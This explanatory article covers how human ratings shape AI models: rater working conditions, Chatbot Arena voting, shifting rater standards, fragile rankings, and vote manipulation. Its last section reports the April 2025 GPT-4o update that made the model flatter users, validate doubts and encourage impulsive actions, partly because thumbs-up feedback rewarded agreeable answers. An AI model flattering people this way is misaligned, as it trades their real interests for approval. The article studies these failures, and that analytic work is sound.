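Working conditions can give raters a reason to take shortcuts. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* describes a survey of 160 US data workers and interviews with 15, carried out by a branch of the union and the advocacy group TechEquity. The workers reported medians of $15 an hour and 29 paid hours a week. About two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. At the median wage and hours, eight unpaid hours of waiting would reduce a worker's pay to about $11.76 for each hour at the computer.

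Other answers bear more directly on data quality. Some companies assign each task an estimated completion time, and more than half of the workers who had such estimates felt they were often too short for accurate work. And 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for.

A rater with three minutes to compare two 800-word responses can't read both in full, which would take almost seven minutes at 240 words a minute. The rater may instead judge by length, layout or the opening lines. If many raters do the same, their errors won't cancel out. The workers also complained about unclear evaluation metrics. A rater who doesn't know how a reviewer scores the work has reason to guess what the reviewer likes, especially if a low score could mean losing access to tasks.

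The union organizes these workers and calls for stronger rights for them, so it has an interest in the results. The respondents may not be typical, because workers with complaints or links to a union have more reason to answer. Even a random sample of 160 would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. "Data workers" is also a broad category that includes people who rate search results.

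The union and TechEquity conclude that workers' lack of control leads to riskier AI systems. The survey supports the claim that workers lack control, but not that this makes AI systems riskier, because it recorded what workers said about their jobs and didn't test their ratings. A company could test the second claim by randomly giving some raters twice as long and comparing their choices with everyone else's.

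### Who votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena's voters are unpaid and have no deadlines. Researchers launched the site in 2023, and it later became LMArena and then, in January 2026, Arena. Visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models, and vote for one of them, a tie, or both being bad. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the reveal count toward the ranking, which prevents people from voting for a favorite brand.

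*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a paper by the site's operators, reports about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024. About 77% of conversations were in English. The operators expected most users to be hobbyists and researchers interested in the latest models. By Arena's count, the site has since grown to more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes, and the operators now say the community also includes students, developers and everyday users. They don't give the share of each group, so it is unclear whether growth has made the voters more typical of the public.

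Voting is less concentrated than in some paid datasets. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024. The most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes, or roughly 70 each. By comparison, about 20 workers produced 80% of Anthropic's Mechanical Turk data. But the voter records are based on network addresses, so one person can appear as several voters, or several people as one.

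### What voters reward

*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) points out that free access to chatbots attracts people to sites where they vote on responses, but nothing rewards them for voting carefully. To check the quality of votes, Chiang and colleagues had graduate students judge some of the same pairs. The students checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each pair. They agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time, and with each other 79% to 90% of the time.

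The operators attribute most of the difference between the voters and the two students to voters who made mistakes or missed factual errors. In one set of comparisons, voters chose GPT-4 Turbo over the older GPT-3.5 Turbo 76% of the time, while the students chose it 83% and 89% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo's opponents in this test were much weaker, so agreement would probably be lower for the closely matched models at the top of the ranking. The students were from Berkeley, so their agreement with voters is better evidence that the votes are accurate than that they reflect the wider public's values.

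Developers can train a model to suit these voters. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 on LMArena, and it ranked second. Meta had labelled it as experimental, but many users assumed it was the released model (Digital Watch, *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*). The released version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers that voters had seen. LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model for human preference (Willison, 2025). LMArena then added the released version to the site and changed its rules.

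Arena also adjusts for style in some rankings. In general, such an adjustment adds a term to the Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds of preferring A = difference in model scores + β × difference in style

Here β is the effect of a feature such as length, estimated from all the votes. Suppose voters choose A over B 60% of the time, which gives log-odds of 0.41, and A's extra length accounts for 0.30 of that. The adjusted difference in scores is 0.11, so A would win about 53% of the time if the answers were equally long. The adjustment is useful if voters mistake length for quality, but it removes a real preference if they want longer answers, and the votes alone aren't enough to determine which is true.

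### Voters who become harder to please

Voters' standards can also change. Chen and colleagues studied pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed and found that, for the same pair, the share of votes saying both answers were bad rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had enough votes in both 2023 and 2024 to compare directly, and the share rose for all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

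Changes in who visited the site can't explain all of this, because the same voters also became harsher, by 1.90 points a month. Newcomers in 2024 were harsher on their first recorded vote than newcomers in 2023. The rise remained after the researchers adjusted for the language, difficulty and type of prompt, although people may have asked harder questions in ways the records don't capture. Chen and colleagues think better chatbots raised people's expectations. Across the whole site, where the models were also improving, the share of "both are bad" votes was about the same at the end (20.6%) as at the start (19.4%).

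Choices between two answers were more stable than judgments of whether an answer was acceptable. Among votes that picked a single winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024, though it had fallen by as much as 9 points in the first months of the data, when there were few votes. If a developer combines "acceptable" labels from different years, the older labels therefore reflect a lower standard. Asking which answer is better largely avoids this problem.

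A developer can reduce this problem by continuing to collect ratings of some unchanged models. Chen and colleagues estimated each month's change in raters' standards from other models' pairs and subtracted it from a given model's results. This correction cut the average upward trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

### How few votes can change a ranking

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) looked for the smallest set of results whose removal would change first place. It tested several chatbot rankings and, for comparison, basketball results.

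| Ranking | Who judged | Results removed | Share of all results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Volunteers | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | – | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Vision Arena | Volunteers | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena | Volunteers | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

In the two influential Chatbot Arena votes, the second-placed model had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets strongly affect Bradley-Terry scores, because the effect of a result depends on the gap between the actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and the predicted chance of winning. The gap is 0.5 for a loss to an equal opponent and 0.95 for a loss to an opponent the model was predicted to beat 95% of the time.

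The finding is less alarming than it first appears because Huang and colleagues searched for the most damaging votes. Losing two votes at random would almost never change which model ranked first. The top two models were also practically tied, and both were versions of GPT-4. The basketball result shows that close rankings can be fragile even without careless voters. MT-bench's expert judges and carefully written questions may have made its ranking more stable, but it also compared only six models, which may have left a wider gap at the top.

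Random voting is a more realistic threat than the loss of two chosen votes. Huang and colleagues cite an experiment in which replacing 10% of Chatbot Arena votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

Voters could also manipulate the ranking deliberately. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimated from an offline simulation that about a thousand votes could alter the ranking if the site had no effective defenses. Huang and colleagues cite another analysis in which a few hundred votes among 1.7 million were enough. Neither estimate is evidence that anyone has rigged the real ranking, but developers have a commercial reason to want a high position.

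### The operators' replies and safeguards

When the researchers simulated an attack, the site already had bot protection, limits on voting speed and methods for detecting malicious users. They worked with its operators on further defenses, including logins and tests that voters are human, and concluded that these would make manipulation much more expensive.

Detecting suspicious voters is difficult. Chiang and colleagues developed a test that compares each person's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. They tried it on 25 people who had entered repetitive or meaningless prompts and 25 ordinary users. At its stricter setting, it flagged only 13 of the first group and one of the second. Such a test could also flag honest voters with unusual tastes.

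*The Leaderboard Illusion*, an analysis summarized by Huang and colleagues, argued that large developers could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Luck alone would make that score too high. With 1,000 votes, the typical random error is about 11 points on Arena's scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison. The best of ten identical versions would therefore score about 17 points too high on average.

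In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena defended the site's integrity and explained that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve users' experience. The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, still allow developers to test several unreleased versions. But after a model's release, Arena marks any score from private testing as preliminary until enough new votes come in. These votes remove the advantage of a lucky score, but developers still benefit from choosing the version that best suits Arena's voters, because the new votes come from the same kind of people.

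Outsiders need the votes to check the ranking. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* promised to publish all the votes behind the public ranking from July 2025. Under the April 2026 rules, Arena promises to publish only a fraction of the site's data, but maintains that this is enough for anyone to audit the ranking.

### Thumbs-up signals and the flattering GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

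OpenAI first explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), described several changes combined in the update, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changes to how the model used memory, and fresher data. OpenAI believed that together these had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

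OpenAI called its assessment early and gave no figure for how much of the problem came from the thumbs signal. Its account therefore supports the claim that the clicks contributed, but not that they were the only cause. OpenAI could measure their effect by retraining the same update without the thumbs signal and comparing the results, but the account describes no such test.

A small change in a signal's weight can have a large effect. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the thumbs signal makes up 20% of the total, the candid answer leads by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2, or 0.4 points. At 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points. With a weak drift penalty (τ = 0.1), a model that started with no preference between the two would give the candid answer 98% of the time at the 20% weight,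 but only 12% of the time at the 40% weight. These numbers are invented because OpenAI hasn't published the real weights.

The problem could have arisen even if every click had been honest and the people who clicked had been typical users. A thumbs-up records whether someone liked an answer at the time, and people can sincerely like flattery that later harms them. Recruiting a more representative group of users wouldn't correct that.

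OpenAI's main test with users had the same weakness. Before the release, it gave the model to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs ratings, choices between responses and use of ChatGPT. The results were good. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users seemed to like it. It later called this the wrong decision.

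OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when users' ratings were good. That gives more weight to the judgment of its staff, who work from its Model Spec, and less to users' immediate reactions. Internal documents that Cox saw in 2026 show that OpenAI's paid raters are also training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic, though one of their guides also calls for responses that are "appropriately warm".
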